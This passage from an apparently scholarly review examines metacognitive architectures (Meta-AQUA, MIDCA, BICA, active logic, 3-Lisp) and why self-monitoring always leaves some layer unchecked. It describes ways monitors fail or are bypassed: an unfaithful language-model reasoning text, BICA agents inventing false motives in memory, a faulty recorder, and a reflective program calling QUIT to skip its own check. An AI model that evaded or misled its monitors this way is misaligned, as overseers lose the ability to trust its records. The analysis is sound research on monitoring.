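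Caro and colleagues conclude that two cycles allow better performance than one. Their test shows that monitoring memory can help, but it included no single-cycle version for comparison. Meta-AQUA records memory searches in the same trace as inferences, so one cycle might have found the same cause. This would have been harder for MIDCA, which doesn't monitor memory. The second cycle changes little about the regress, because both cycles monitor the object level and neither monitors the other.

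Soar takes snapshots of its working memory, the information it is currently using, as often as every processing cycle. It can later retrieve an old snapshot to check what it did in a similar situation, but it leaves these retrievals out of new snapshots. Nolte and colleagues quote its developer, John Laird, explaining that including them would "lead to extremely large episodes".

Soar probably leaves retrievals out of its snapshots because a retrieved snapshot becomes part of working memory, so the next snapshot would contain a copy of it. Suppose a snapshot normally holds 100 items and Soar retrieves the previous snapshot in every cycle. If Soar stored each snapshot in full, the first would hold 100 items, the second 200, the third 300, and the thousandth 100,000. Together they would hold about 50 million items, compared with 100,000 without the retrievals. But if Soar makes a bad decision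 because it retrieved a misleading episode, its record of that decision won't include the retrieval.

### The arithmetic of a trace that records its own reading

Soar's problem is a special case of a more general one. Suppose a monitor reads every entry in a trace and its reading also goes into the trace, where the monitor has to read it too. Let *n* be the number of original events and *c* the average number of new entries that inspecting one entry creates. The first reading covers *n* entries and creates *cn* more. Reading those creates *c*²*n*, and so on. The total is

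*n* + *cn* + *c*²*n* + *c*³*n* + … = *n*/(1 − *c*), if *c* is less than 1.

With 1,000 events and *c* = 0.2, the readings add 200 entries, then 40, then 8, and so on, for a total of about 1,250. Complete self-recording therefore makes the log only a quarter longer than recording the events alone. With *c* = 0.9 the total is 10,000, which is large but finite. The most natural rule, logging one line for each line read, gives *c* = 1, so each reading adds another 1,000 entries and the monitor never finishes. If the monitor also logs a verdict on each line, *c* is 2, the readings double in size, and the tenth adds more than a million entries.

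In MIDCA, only object-level phases trigger a meta-level cycle, so *c* is 0. The six object-level phases trigger six cycles, or 36 meta-level phases. If each of those also triggered a cycle, *c* would be 6, and there would be 216 phases at the third level and 1,296 at the fourth. Morgan's tracing language avoids this growth for a monitoring task by not sending the task its own events.

A designer who wants some self-recording has to get *c* below 1, either by summarising or by leaving things out. Metacat, a program that solves letter puzzles by analogy, keeps only a few dozen of the hundreds of events in a run. Nolte and colleagues found little information on how it determines which events are important. A monitor that reads the trace depends on this selection and has no access to the discarded events. MIDCA instead limits the work of reading, since its meta-level reads only the segment for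 the latest phase. It may therefore overlook a fault whose cause lies several phases back.

The regress argument still holds when *c* is small. Suppose the monitor writes one summary line, such as "entries 1 to 5, no fault", for every five entries it reads, so that *c* = 0.2. Starting from 1,000 events, the log stops growing at 1,249 entries, one short of the formula's total because a log has no fractions of entries. After the last summary, the monitor reads the four remaining entries, which are too few to produce another summary, so those four inspections are never recorded or checked. A finite log always ends with a reading that no later reading covers. The formula shows that a program can record nearly all of its self-inspection, though never all of it, and that may be good enough in practice.

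### Many monitors, one recorder

A shared trace makes monitors easy to add. Suppose a designer wants to check that MIDCA's planning never changes its goal. The trace already records the current goal before and after each planning step, so the new monitor only has to compare the two, without new sensors or changes to the planner. Ten such monitors could read the same trace, and a third level could read it as easily as a second.

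The new monitor has to understand the trace's format. Cox's group tried adding Meta-AQUA to MIDCA, but Meta-AQUA is written in Lisp and MIDCA in Python. Caro and colleagues, who include Cox, describe the sharing of memory between them as "extremely convoluted". The monitor can also check only what the trace contains. None of the seven items in MIDCA's trace is a time, so the trace alone can't show that planning took unusually long. CARINA can check for this because it stores a start time and an end time for each function.

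All these monitors depend on the recorder, much as the layers of SALS depend on its virtual machine. If the recorder leaves out a step or writes a false entry, the monitors can all agree and still be wrong. In the sample record in Caro and colleagues' paper, for example, the start time has 13 digits and the end time has 12. If these times are in milliseconds, the usual unit in JavaScript, the function started in July 2019 and finished in December 1974. This is presumably a misprint in the paper, but a monitor that received such an entry from a running program would probably attribute the impossible running time to a fault in the function rather than in the record.

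The monitors can't easily catch such errors, because the trace is their only view of the reasoning. Catriona Kennedy worked with Aaron Sloman on detecting intrusions from records of which rules had fired. Nolte and colleagues single her out for treating the recorder as something that needs protection. She argued that nothing should be able to alter it, and that even the object level should have no influence over the traces of its own activity. This would stop a damaged or hostile program from falsifying its history, but it wouldn't help if the designers had built a recorder that omits something important.

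The problem is harder with large language models. Meta-AQUA and MIDCA record a step because they have carried it out, but a language model generates its reasoning as text, in the same way as its answers. Nolte and colleagues cite doubts about whether such text is a valid trace of any procedure, and warn that it may be a hallucination that only resembles human thinking. Several monitors reading this text would share its errors, as they would with a faulty recorder.

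Evidence from the outside world helps these systems detect a fault, but they have only the trace to identify which component caused it. In the story of Lynn and the ball, Meta-AQUA learns that its prediction was wrong from the story itself, which the recorder cannot change. If the recorder had left out the memory search that produced the idea of hurting the ball, the program would still detect its mistake. But it would have to find the cause in a trace with no memory search in it, and it would probably attribute the mistake to an inference instead.

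## BICA and active logic: reasoners that examine themselves

MIDCA's trace records how the program plans, but not how the meta-level checks the planning. A designer can avoid that gap by having no separate meta-level and using the same machinery both to reason and to examine that reasoning. Because each examination is also ordinary reasoning, the machinery can examine it too.

The cognitive scientist Alexei Samsonovich helped to develop BICA ("biologically inspired cognitive architecture"), a family of programs from George Mason University. Nolte and colleagues report his argument that a system that thinks with one module and examines the thinking with another does not have true metacognition, because its cognition is never directed at itself. Similarly, in *There's no me in meta* (2008), the computer scientist Don Perlis regards two parts of a system as in effect distinct systems passing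 information between them if one monitors the other without any self-reference.

This dispute is partly about a word. A company that hires outside accountants has not audited itself, but its accounts may be more trustworthy as a result. For monitoring, the word matters less than whether a reasoner that examines itself leaves anything unmonitored.

### Mental states in BICA

Samsonovich and De Jong, in *Designing A Self-Aware Neuromorphic Hybrid*, divide BICA's working memory into mental states. A mental state is a collection of perceptions, ideas and intentions that belong to one version of the agent's self, such as the agent now or the agent a moment ago. Each has a label:

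- I-Now holds what the agent currently perceives and the actions it is considering.
- I-Previous holds what has just happened.
- I-Goal holds what the agent is supposed to achieve.
- I-Next holds the action it has chosen and the result it expects.
- I-Meta holds a representation of the other mental states and of how they fit together in a plan.

When the agent acts, I-Next becomes I-Now, I-Now becomes I-Previous, and the old I-Previous goes into long-term memory under a label such as I-Past.

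George Mason University's *An Integrated Self-Aware Cognitive Architecture* (2008) illustrates this with a conversation in a virtual city. A character called Boss steps out of a robot vehicle, tells it to go home and fill its tank, and says he will take a train. I-Now then contains the ideas of going home, filling the tank, and offering Boss a ride to the station. I-Meta contains the aim of helping Boss achieve his goals, which the ride would serve. The agent makes the offer, the labels shift, and Boss declines because he likes to walk.

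To examine its own plans, the program puts I-Meta in the position of I-Now. The agent then reasons about the plan to go home and fill the tank as it would otherwise reason about the street. This needs no new mechanism because mental states are passive data, and a single program, the driving engine, runs all of them regardless of label.

Samsonovich and De Jong propose a similar method for correcting emotional bias. A mental state called I-Feel copies the contents of I-Now and changes or deletes items until a trained neural network classifies the result as neutral. If the network detects a serious bias in I-Now, the two states swap labels, so the edited copy takes control and the original continues to suggest ideas. The correction depends on the network's training, since a network that had learned to classify a certain bias as neutral would leave it in place.

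### A puzzle with a twisted bridge

Samsonovich and De Jong (2003), in *Meta-Cognitive Architecture for Team Agents*, had tried an earlier version of the design on a puzzle in which the fault lies in the observer. Two software agents, Circle and Triangle, have to spell MIRACLE from seven letters scattered over a rectangular area. The R is backwards, and the agents cannot flip letters. A bridge attached to the area is twisted like a Möbius strip, so anything that crosses it comes out mirrored. The agents do not know this at the start.

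1. Circle crosses the bridge. The R now looks right, but the C, L and E look reversed. (M, I and A look the same in a mirror.)
2. This conflicts with what Circle expected, so it uses its memory to look for a recent event that would explain the change. It tries simple explanations first.
3. Working in I-Meta, Circle considers its current self from the outside and imagines that it was flipped.
4. One flip explains everything it sees. Circle infers that the bridge causes flipping and sends this hypothesis to Triangle.
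5. Both agents use the hypothesis in their planning, and they soon complete the word.

After a discovery like this, I-Meta can take over as I-Now, while the old I-Now gets the label I-False-Belief.

Circle diagnosed a fault in itself using the same flipped eyes and reasoning machinery that the fault had misled. It could do this because it had memories from before the crossing, which the fault had not affected. If Circle had started out flipped, it would have had no earlier view to compare with the new one.

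The puzzle also made self-diagnosis easy, because flips were the only hidden events possible in this world and the programmers had given the agents the concept of flipping. Although thinking and self-examination shared a memory, the early version still had a specialised component, Ego, for resolving internal conflicts and evaluating the agent's own behaviour.

### Hierarchical and loopy self-examination

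Perlis calls self-examination "hierarchical" if the looker is separate from what it looks at. He models this on the logician Alfred Tarski's hierarchy of languages, in which each language can refer only to expressions of a language defined before it. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) use the same word for architectures such as MIDCA, whose designers add specialised modules "on top" of cognition to monitor and modify it.

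Self-examination is "loopy" if the examiner and what it examines are intertwined, or even the same thing. Perlis gives the example "This sentence has five words", which is true, harmless and about itself, yet Tarski's hierarchy excludes it. English speakers likewise discuss English in English, and need only a few extra terms such as "word" and "spell".

An old objection to loopy self-examination comes from the psychologist William James, whom Perlis quotes at length. James divided the stream of thought into resting places, which are conclusions, and flights, which lead from one conclusion to the next. He thought flights were very hard to observe. Stopping a flight to look at it destroys it, just as catching a snowflake in a warm hand melts it. If the observer waits for the conclusion instead, it outshines everything that led to it. James also compared the attempt to turning up the gas quickly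 enough "to see how the darkness looks". Comte had similar doubts about a thinker observing itself thinking.

Perlis asks whether a mental activity could continue at full speed while the reasoner examines it from within. His approach, active logic, partly achieves this.

### Active logic and a contradiction

In active logic, every inference takes one step of actual time, and the reasoner keeps track of which step it is on. In ordinary logic, reasoning takes no time, so a conclusion that follows from some premises follows at once and for good. Three rules are enough to show how active logic works.

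- The clock rule: from Now(*t*), infer Now(*t* + 1).
- Ordinary inference: if *P* and "if *P* then *Q*" are both present at step *t*, infer *Q* at step *t* + 1.
- Contradiction: if *P* and not-*P* are both present at step *t*, infer Contradiction(*t*) at step *t* + 1.

The clock rule is unusual because a reasoner that accepts Now(10) has to give it up one step later. The contradiction rule is about the reasoner's own conclusions, so in a two-level design it would belong to the meta-level. In active logic it is one more rule that uses the previous step, and the machinery applies it like the others. Perlis thinks people see two levels here only because logic classes taught them to.

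The following derivation adapts one of his examples, in which a robot hears that robot 17 is leaking oil and has to work out that it is robot 17. Suppose it has two standing rules: "if robot 17 is leaking, I am leaking" and "if the floor under me is dry, I am not leaking". Messages and sensor readings last for one step. Other beliefs carry over to the next step unless their opposite is also present, in which case the robot drops both. (Perlis mentions other possible responses to contradictory data, such as looking for more evidence or asking for help.)

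| Step | Clock | What the robot has besides its two rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Now(10) | The message "robot 17 is leaking" and the reading "the floor under me is dry" |
| 11 | Now(11) | "I am leaking" and "I am not leaking" |
| 12 | Now(12) | Contradiction(11) |

At step 11 the robot draws two contradictory conclusions. At step 12 it detects the contradiction, withdraws both conclusions, and keeps a dated record of the conflict. In classical logic, the contradiction would have allowed the robot to infer any conclusion, including a dangerous one.

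The record shows that something went wrong, but not what. The message could be false, the sensor could be broken, or the oil could be dripping somewhere else, which would make the second rule wrong. If the robot stores the message and the reading as lasting beliefs, it would draw both conclusions again at step 12, withdraw them again, and repeat the cycle indefinitely. To stop, it would have to distrust one of the four items behind the clash, and Contradiction(11) doesn't identify which. The contradiction rule also applies only to an explicit clash. If the floor sensor were off and the message were false, the robot would conclude that it was leaking and have no reason to doubt it.

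Active logic answers half of James's worry. The robot inspects step 11 as part of step 12, where it can also draw other conclusions, so it does not have to stop reasoning to inspect itself. But it can inspect only finished sentences. The record includes "I am leaking" but not the operation that matched the message to the rule and produced that sentence. The robot can therefore examine what James called the resting places of thought, but not the flights between them.

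### The newest step

At each step, the reasoner looks back at the previous one, so it can examine the contents of step *t* at step *t* + 1 at the earliest. If it stops at step *T*, it will have been able to examine every step up to *T* − 1, but not *T* itself. In the example, nothing has yet examined the robot's decision at step 12 to withdraw both conclusions.

How active logic fits the regress argument depends on what counts as a component. If the whole reasoner is one component, it monitors itself, which violates the premise that rules out loops. If each step is a separate component, there is no loop, and the single level behaves like a stack of monitors spread out over time. Step 12 examines step 11, step 13 examines step 12, and the chain ends at an unexamined last step, as it does in a self-recording log.

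In a run of 1,000 steps, only the newest goes unexamined, but that is the step the robot is about to act on. At step 11, it could have driven to the repair shop because it had concluded that it was leaking, or kept working because it had concluded that it was not. A designer could have prevented both mistakes by making the robot wait one step before acting on any conclusion. But the robot would then act on the result of a check it had not examined, and a longer wait would only move the problem to a later step.

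### What the common engine leaves unmonitored

In principle, these designs can examine any of their own sentences or mental states. BICA can process any mental state from another one, and it could later examine I-Meta in turn. Active logic can examine any sentence one step after it appears.

Reasoners that examine themselves can also avoid a regress of self-models. If a system contained a full copy of itself, the copy would have to contain a copy, and so on. Arzi-Gonczarowski (2005), in *Metacognition the Mathematical Way*, proposes a solution in ISAAC, a mathematical model of cognition that she had not yet implemented. When the system refers to itself, it looks up its current contents instead of storing a second set, a technique programmers know as "call by name". This avoids infinite data structures, but repeated lookups are slow, and some values stored to save time will be out of date.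 She concedes that vicious circles could still occur. Her example is the drunkard in *The Little Prince*, who accurately perceives that he is ashamed of drinking but drinks to forget the shame, which perpetuates it.

The engine that processes the sentences and mental states is harder to monitor. Suppose a programming error makes the active-logic engine overlook the word "not" when it compares two sentences. At step 11 the robot would still have "I am leaking" and "I am not leaking", but the engine would fail to detect the conflict and never derive Contradiction(11), so the robot would carry both beliefs forward. The programming error would have disabled the check that might have revealed it. If the engine froze, it could not run another step to detect the freeze.

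BICA has the same weakness. According to George Mason University, the driving engine carries out all the rules by which mental states change and enforces a set of "self axioms" that the programmers built in below the symbolic level. These axioms require the agent to treat its Self as a single unit without parts, consistent over time, and the only author of the actions it initiates. They are false as a description of the program, since the architecture has eight components. Samsonovich and De Jong acknowledge that the axioms are beliefs and that the Self is an imaginary abstraction. But an agent that reasons about a Self without parts has trouble tracing a fault to one part. Circle could conclude that it had been flipped, because that happened to it as a whole, but a fault in the driving engine would not fit into its self-model.

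The axioms can also lead to false records. In one form of learning that Samsonovich and De Jong describe, an agent makes random moves until some of them happen to achieve its goal. It then revisits its memory, invents motives for the successful moves, and stores the belief that it was following a method all along. This helps it learn, because it can test the method in new situations and reject it if it fails. But a monitor that later read the memory to find out why the agent had moved would get a wrong answer.

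### Self-access against independence

A reasoner that examines itself has this weakness, but it also has much better access to the reasoning it monitors. In SALS, the reflective layer can read the deliberative layer's goals only as labels. In BICA, I-Meta and I-Now share a format, so BICA can represent the same things in both.

Samsonovich and De Jong give a case where this would help. An agent guards a simulated network of 24 computers and practises by attacking it, pretending to be a hacker. A real hacker may break in during the exercise. The agent can tell the two apart if it runs two mental states at once. I-Pretend carries out the mock attack, while I-Real watches the network and has access to what I-Pretend is doing. Any intrusion that is not in I-Pretend's plans must be someone else's. A monitor without that access would raise an alarm at every practice attack.

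When a system reasons and checks its reasoning with the same engine, the check is not independent, because any fault in the engine also affects the check. Defenders of a single level can reply that separate modules are often no more independent. Meta-AQUA, MIDCA and SALS all reuse one method at several levels, so a separate monitoring module adds little protection against a bug in that method.

The reply is correct about those systems, but it shows only that separation is not enough. A designer can write a separate monitor differently, run it on another machine, or give it a different source of information, but can do none of this if the monitor and the reasoner are the same program. Even a simple outside timer could detect that the engine had frozen, which the engine could never do for itself. A single level is therefore suited to catching faults in the content of the reasoning, such as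 a false belief or a bad plan, but does little to catch faults in the engine itself.

### How far anyone has tested these designs

The evidence for BICA consists mainly of prototypes and demonstrations. By 2008 the George Mason team had built prototypes of the core components, including the driving engine, and recorded them running. They also proposed tests of human-like abilities, including one in which a surveillance agent has to work out from two memories whether a suspect seen driving away from a crime scene has an alibi. Passing this test would show that the agent can reason from its memories, but not how often it catches its own errors. In *Assessing the role of metacognition in GMU BICA*, Kalish, Samsonovich and colleagues later tested what metacognition contributes to planning, using a prototype that controlled a virtual robot in a navigation task. Nolte and colleagues found 11 relevant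 reports on the BICA family, more than on almost any other architecture they reviewed, but learned very little from them about how the programs process their records.

Active logic led to a more practical design, the metacognitive loop. It compares a system's expectations with its observations, assesses any mismatch, and recommends a response, such as repeating a sensor reading. Like Minsky's B-brain, it needs little knowledge of the task. *Logic, self-awareness and self-improvement* (2005) describes working systems that handled disturbances better once they had such a loop. This is stronger evidence than there is for BICA, but it supports using a separate monitor. Perlis places the loop at the meta-level, and Nolte and colleagues class its family as two-level designs. Some later versions are add-ons for programs that have no metacognition.

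The loop also brings back the unmonitored top layer. Perlis suggests it would be more interesting if it had to catch its own mistakes. He imagines a system that could conclude that an activity was taking too long and had to stop, "including this very reasoning about it", and then move on to something else. In 2008 he wrote that his group had not yet built one, "or even tried very hard".

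## 3-Lisp: an endless tower of interpreters on a finite machine

BICA and active logic let a program examine its beliefs and plans, but not the engine that processes them. The programming language 3-Lisp lets a program examine the engine too. Brian Cantwell Smith designed it in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), so that a program could examine how it was running, then examine that examination, and so on "to arbitrary depth". 3-Lisp drops finiteness, one of the three premises of the regress argument.

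This ability is generally called computational reflection. Maes (1987), in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection*, defines it as a system computing about its own computation in a way that may affect that computation. The system must contain a representation of itself, causally connected to it so that a change in either produces a matching change in the other. Smith (1984), in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, gives the example of a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. He needs a description of what he was doing when he capsized, and his conclusions have to change how he paddles. In 3-Lisp, editing the description of a running program changes what the program does next. A trace also provides a description, but editing it does not change the reasoning it records.

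### An interpreter written in its own language

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. It reads an expression such as `(+ 2 3)`, which is Lisp for 2 + 3, works out the result, and moves on. At any moment it has to keep track of three things:

- the expression it is working on;
- the environment, which lists the current values of the variables;
- the continuation, which is the rest of the computation, or what to do with the result.

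In `(* 10 (+ 2 3))`, the continuation of the addition is "multiply by 10, print the answer, and read the next line".

Programmers often write an interpreter in a different language from the programs it runs. Des Rivières (1984), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, gives the example of a BASIC program run by an interpreter in machine language. A program in microcode may run that interpreter, and the hardware runs the microcode. Together they form a short tower of interpreters.

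A Lisp interpreter written in Lisp is called a meta-circular interpreter. Smith gives two reasons for the word "circular". The interpreter does nothing until another processor runs it, and a reader must already know Lisp to tell what it would do. For example, its code for addition may simply use Lisp's own addition. An ordinary meta-circular interpreter also has no causal connection to the processor that runs it, so it is only a model of that processor.

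### The tower and its reflective procedures

Smith builds 3-Lisp in steps from a simpler dialect, 2-Lisp. In 2-Lisp/1, the underlying processor runs a 2-Lisp interpreter written in 2-Lisp, and that interpreter runs the user's program. 2-Lisp/2 adds a second copy of the interpreter between the first copy and the processor. Each added copy makes programs slower but doesn't change their results. 3-Lisp is the limit as the number of copies grows without end, with one change that connects the levels.

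The result is a reflective tower, a chain of interpreters in which each runs the one below and gives access to its workings. The user's program is at level 0, the interpreter that runs it is at level 1, the interpreter that runs that interpreter is at level 2, and so on.

In 3-Lisp, reflective procedures connect a program to its interpreter. A reflective procedure runs one level above the program that calls it, whereas an ordinary procedure runs at the same level. It acts as if the user had added a few lines to the interpreter, and it receives the call's unevaluated expressions, the environment, and the continuation.

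Smith's procedure BOUND, which tests whether a variable has a value, shows why this is useful. An ordinary procedure could not do this, because the interpreter would look up the variable's value before making the call and fail if there was none. BOUND instead receives the variable's name and looks for it in the environment. Users can define many other features in the same way, including some that most languages have to build in, such as "if".

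A reflective procedure can itself call reflective procedures, which run another level up. The tower has to be endless because, with only five levels, a program at the fifth would have no level above it to run a reflective procedure.

### A session with QUIT

Des Rivières demonstrates the tower with a reflective procedure called QUIT, which ignores its three inputs and returns the word DONE. The number in each prompt identifies the interpreter reading the user's input. The tower behaves as though someone at level 4 had started the interpreter at level 3, which had started level 2, which had started level 1.

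| Input | Reply | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `1> (define QUIT (lambda reflect [args env cont] 'DONE))` | `1= 'QUIT` | The level-1 interpreter stores the definition. |
| `1> (quit)` | `2= 'DONE` | QUIT runs as part of the level-1 interpreter and ends it. Level 2 prints the result. |
| `2> (+ 2 (quit))` | `3= 'DONE` | QUIT ends the level-2 interpreter. The addition never takes place. |
| `3> (read-normalise-print 1 global)` | `1>` | The user starts a new interpreter under level 3 and labels it 1. |
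| `1> (read-normalise-print 2001 global)` | `2001>` | The user starts another one under that, with an arbitrary label. |
| `2001> (quit)` | `1= 'DONE` | Control returns to the interpreter that started number 2001. |
| `1> (quit)` | `3= 'DONE` | Control returns to level 3, which started the new number 1. |

A procedure in the interpreter normally finishes by passing its result to the continuation, which eventually prints an answer and reads the next line. QUIT returns DONE without using the continuation, so the level-1 interpreter ends. Level 2 was running that interpreter as a program, so it prints the program's result, DONE, and waits for more input. In the third line, "add 2" was part of the discarded continuation, so it never ran.

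### Boring levels and the degree of introspection

No machine can run infinitely many interpreters. Des Rivières's solution starts from the fact that nearly all of them do the same work. Level 1 runs the user's program, which could be anything, but level 2 runs the level-1 interpreter, whose text the language designer already has. Level 3 runs another copy of that text, and so does every level above it. He makes this precise with three definitions:

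- Kernel expressions are the parts of the interpreter's text that it uses when it runs another copy of itself.
- A level is boring if it processes only kernel expressions.
- The degree of introspection of a program, *D*, is the smallest number *m* such that, when the program runs at level 0, every level above *m* is boring.

An ordinary program has *D* = 1, because level 1 processes the user's expressions and the levels above it process only the interpreter. If the program calls a user-written reflective procedure, that procedure runs at level 1, so level 2 has to process it and *D* is at least 2. If that procedure calls another user-written reflective procedure, *D* is at least 3.

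*D* can also be infinite. Suppose a reflective procedure does nothing but call itself. A call from level 0 runs it at level 1, its call to itself runs at level 2, and so on, so no level is boring. Des Rivières accepts that such a program never finishes, just as a procedure that calls itself forever never finishes in an ordinary language.

For every other program, the tower resembles the decimal 0.25000…, which has infinitely many digits but needs only two of them written down.

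### Restarting and level-shifting

Suppose an underlying processor, *G*, can run any 3-Lisp program with *D* = 1. Such a processor is fairly easy to build, because 3-Lisp without user-written reflective procedures is much like Scheme, a conventional dialect of Lisp. *G* can also run a program with *D* = 2 if the programmer places one copy of the 3-Lisp interpreter between *G* and the program. *G* then runs the interpreter as its program, and because every level is now one lower relative to *G*, that program has *D* = 1. In general, a program with *D* = *n* needs *n* − 1 copies of the interpreter.

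It is usually impossible to tell what *D* is without running the program, so the simplest method is to find out by trial:

1. *G* runs the program directly, as if *D* were 1.
2. If *G* reaches a point where user code has to run at a higher level, it abandons the attempt and starts again with one more copy of the interpreter in between.
3. It repeats the second step until the program finishes.

This restart method works for every program with a finite *D*. If the program had already asked the user a question, *G* can store the answer and replay it. The method is slow because each copy of the interpreter typically slows the program down by at least a factor of ten. If the factor were 50, a program with *D* = 4 would run 125,000 times slower than without the three extra copies.

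Level-shifting avoids both the restart and most of the slowdown. When *G* needs a higher level, it constructs the state that level would have been in if it had been running from the beginning, and continues from there. When the higher level becomes boring again, *G* moves back down.

For example, Smith's reflective procedure THREE passes the number 3 to its continuation, and the program `(+ 11 (three))`, which calls it, has *D* = 2.

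1. *G* acts as the level-1 interpreter. It finds that `+` is an ordinary procedure, so it works out the two inputs. The first, 11, is already a number.
2. It turns to `(three)`. The continuation is now "add this to 11, print the sum, and read the next line".
3. It finds that THREE is a reflective procedure written by the user. THREE has to run at level 1, so level 2 is no longer boring.
4. *G* shifts up. It converts the environment and continuation from its own internal format into 3-Lisp data, takes over the role of the level-2 interpreter, and runs THREE at level 1.
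5. THREE passes 3 to the continuation, which adds it to 11 and prints 14. The continuation belongs to the interpreter's own text, so level 2 is boring again.
6. When the interpreter next calls its central procedure, NORMALISE, to work out the user's next line, *G* shifts back down.

In step 4, *G* has to supply level 2 with a continuation, although it has never run level 2. It can do this because the continuation is always the same. Each main procedure of the 3-Lisp interpreter calls another as its last action, so it has nothing left to do when that call returns. A level that runs this interpreter therefore accumulates no pending work, and whenever it starts on one of the main procedures, its continuation is the one it had at the beginning.

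All but finitely many levels carry no information, because every level that user code has never reached is in a known starting state, which *G* can produce on demand without storing anything. Smith reports that a full processor of this kind takes about 50 lines of 2-Lisp.

### The difficulty of coming back down

User code that has run at a higher level may have left behind something that takes effect later, which des Rivières calls a "time bomb". Suppose a reflective procedure calls the interpreter to evaluate an expression and supplies its own continuation, which doubles the answer. While the interpreter evaluates the expression, level 2 processes only kernel expressions and looks boring. If *G* shifted down and discarded what the user had left at level 1, the answer would never be doubled and the program would give the wrong result.

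Des Rivières thinks that for reflective languages in general it would be very hard to determine when shifting down is safe. 3-Lisp avoids the problem by making it safe to be wrong about whether a level has finished. *G* saves the upper level's state each time it shifts down. Any user code left there can run only when the computation below returns a result, and control must then leave the kernel, which causes *G* to shift up again. In the example, *G* evaluates the expression at the lower level, finds that the continuation is user code, and returns to the upper level to run the doubling.

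### What stays out of reach

The tower has no top, but the real machine has *G*, which Maes describes as a second interpreter, written in another language, that must be guaranteed to behave exactly like the circular one. The tower cannot provide that guarantee. Smith's thesis included a version of *G* in Maclisp, an older dialect, that contained a bug. In the acknowledgements to his later manuscript, *Computational Reflections*, Smith credits des Rivières with finding and repairing it. So a person working on the code from outside found this fault in the unmonitored layer.

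A program inside the tower would have trouble finding such a fault, because *G* also runs the inspection. Maes argues that a reflective system of this kind automatically has an accurate picture of itself, since the interpreter it inspects is the one that runs it. This is true of the ideal tower, but on a real machine *G* runs most of the program in its own way and constructs the picture only when a reflective procedure needs one. If *G* put the wrong value of a variable into the environment in step 4, THREE would have no correct value to compare it with.

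*G* in turn relies on the Lisp system that runs it. *3-lisp*, an online commentary, reports that the 2,003 lines of Smith's original code, once retyped, needed only small changes to run on a modern system. But of the Lisp systems tested, only SBCL handled a certain kind of nested quotation the way the code requires.

Even the ideal tower cannot perform some operations. To add 2 and 2, the level-1 interpreter passes the addition to the interpreter above it, which passes it to the one above that, and so on. Smith remarks that each level "ducks responsibility". No level ever performs an addition, just as nobody in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's chain of borrowers ever bought any sugar. On a real machine, *G* performs the addition.

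The interpreter's description of itself is also deliberately incomplete. Des Rivières says that it explains how variables get their values and how control moves from one step to the next "in the course of error-free computations". It leaves out three subjects:

- how the system handles errors;
- how it stores data structures;
- how it carries out input and output.

A designer could write a fuller description, which would produce a different language with a different *G*. The Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself, raises the question of whether a program can contain a full description of itself. For monitoring, the most serious omission from 3-Lisp's description is errors. Smith adds that 3-Lisp cannot refer to the activity that drives the whole tower, only to the structures it works on, because he had no theory of what a process is.

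### Accounts that do without the tower

Smith explained 3-Lisp with a program written in 3-Lisp, so his readers already had to understand reflection. *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (Wand and Friedman, 1988) explains the tower using ordinary mathematical functions. In Brown, Wand and Friedman's reflective language, an interpreter has an expression, an environment, a continuation and a metacontinuation, which represents the state of the interpreter above and, through it, the rest of the tower.

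The metacontinuation works like a stack of paused interpreters. Shifting up takes the nearest one off the stack and resumes it. Shifting down puts the current one on the stack and starts another below it. A short recursive definition produces a new interpreter whenever a program needs one, so the stack never runs out. In this account, only the bottom interpreter is active. Smith had described the tower both as infinitely many interpreters running at once and as a single process moving between levels, and noted that the behaviour is the same under both descriptions.

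Brown programs can inspect the first three items but not the metacontinuation. Wand and Friedman considered a version without this hidden part, which would have suited Smith's approach better. But in that version, the expression intended to define the tower had no useful meaning in any standard model of the lambda calculus, the mathematical theory of functions on which Lisp draws.

De Volder and Steyaert, in *Construction of the Reflective Tower Based on Open Implementations*, reached a similar limit from another direction. They object that the usual picture of the tower suggests a program can change its interpreter in any way it likes. In every implementation they knew of, the user's additions affect the user's programs and the additions themselves, but never the core of the interpreter. They therefore separate the two parts in an equation:

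*E* = *M*(*E*(*d*))

Here *d* is the text of the user's additions, *M* is the fixed core, and *E* is the finished interpreter. *E* reads the additions, and *M* combines with the result to produce *E*. Replacing the *E* on the right with the whole right-hand side gives *E* = *M*((*M*(*E*(*d*)))(*d*)), and repeating this forever produces an endless tower. Similarly, the equation *x* = 1 + *x*/2 has only one solution, 2, but repeated substitution turns it into the endless sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + ….

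The equation is a loop and its expansion is an infinite chain, so both describe the same system, although the regress argument treated them as two different ways out. Both versions keep *M* fixed. De Volder and Steyaert also tried putting the core's own text, *m*, inside the loop, which gives *E* = (*E*(*m*))(*E*(*d*)). This equation has no unique solution, so it doesn't specify a language, just as *x* = *x* doesn't specify a number. Something has to stay outside the loop to determine what the system does.

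A compiler can remove a level that does nothing new, but the compiler then becomes another unmonitored layer. Des Rivières wrote a compiler for 3-Lisp that worked while programs were running. In *Collapsing Towers of Interpreters* (2018), Nada Amin and Tiark Rompf showed how to turn a stack of interpreters, including ones with modified rules, into a single compiled program without the usual slowdown. They extended the method to a language that, like Brown, has a conceptually endless tower.

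### Access without monitoring

In a reflective tower, a program can inspect and change the interpreter at any level, but no level checks another for faults. An interpreter runs the program below it, including any mistakes. If a user's program subtracts where it should add, level 1 performs the subtraction and level 2 correctly runs level 1. Neither level has any information about what the user wanted. A monitor that could read every line of a program might also lack the program's organising principles, because Smith concluded from writing his thesis that these are often not in the code. He had 3-Lisp working within weeks but needed most of a year to explain why it was the way it was.

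A programmer can use the access to build a monitor. Suppose a reflective procedure, CHECKED, evaluates an expression, tests whether the result is a number between 0 and 100, and only then passes it to the continuation. CHECKED is user code at level 1, so *D* = 2. A second procedure at level 2 could check CHECKED, which makes *D* = 3. With *n* monitors stacked this way, *D* = *n* + 1, and nothing checks the top monitor, as in SALS.

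The endless tower doesn't allow an endless stack of monitors. If every level had its own check, every level would run user code, *D* would be infinite, and the program would never finish. The designer could instead write one check into the interpreter's text, so that every level contained a copy, including any bugs. The copies would be kernel expressions, so the upper levels would be boring and *G* would perform the check itself without running them. The tower fits on a finite machine because almost all of its levels do nothing that could catch a fault.

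The access is also a problem for monitoring, because a program at level 0 can change the interpreter that runs it. In SALS, by contrast, lower layers cannot refer to higher ones. If the expression inside CHECKED calls QUIT, the program ends the level-1 interpreter and the test of the answer never runs, because the test is part of the continuation that QUIT discards.

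## Kennedy and Sloman's agent: monitors that watch and repair each other

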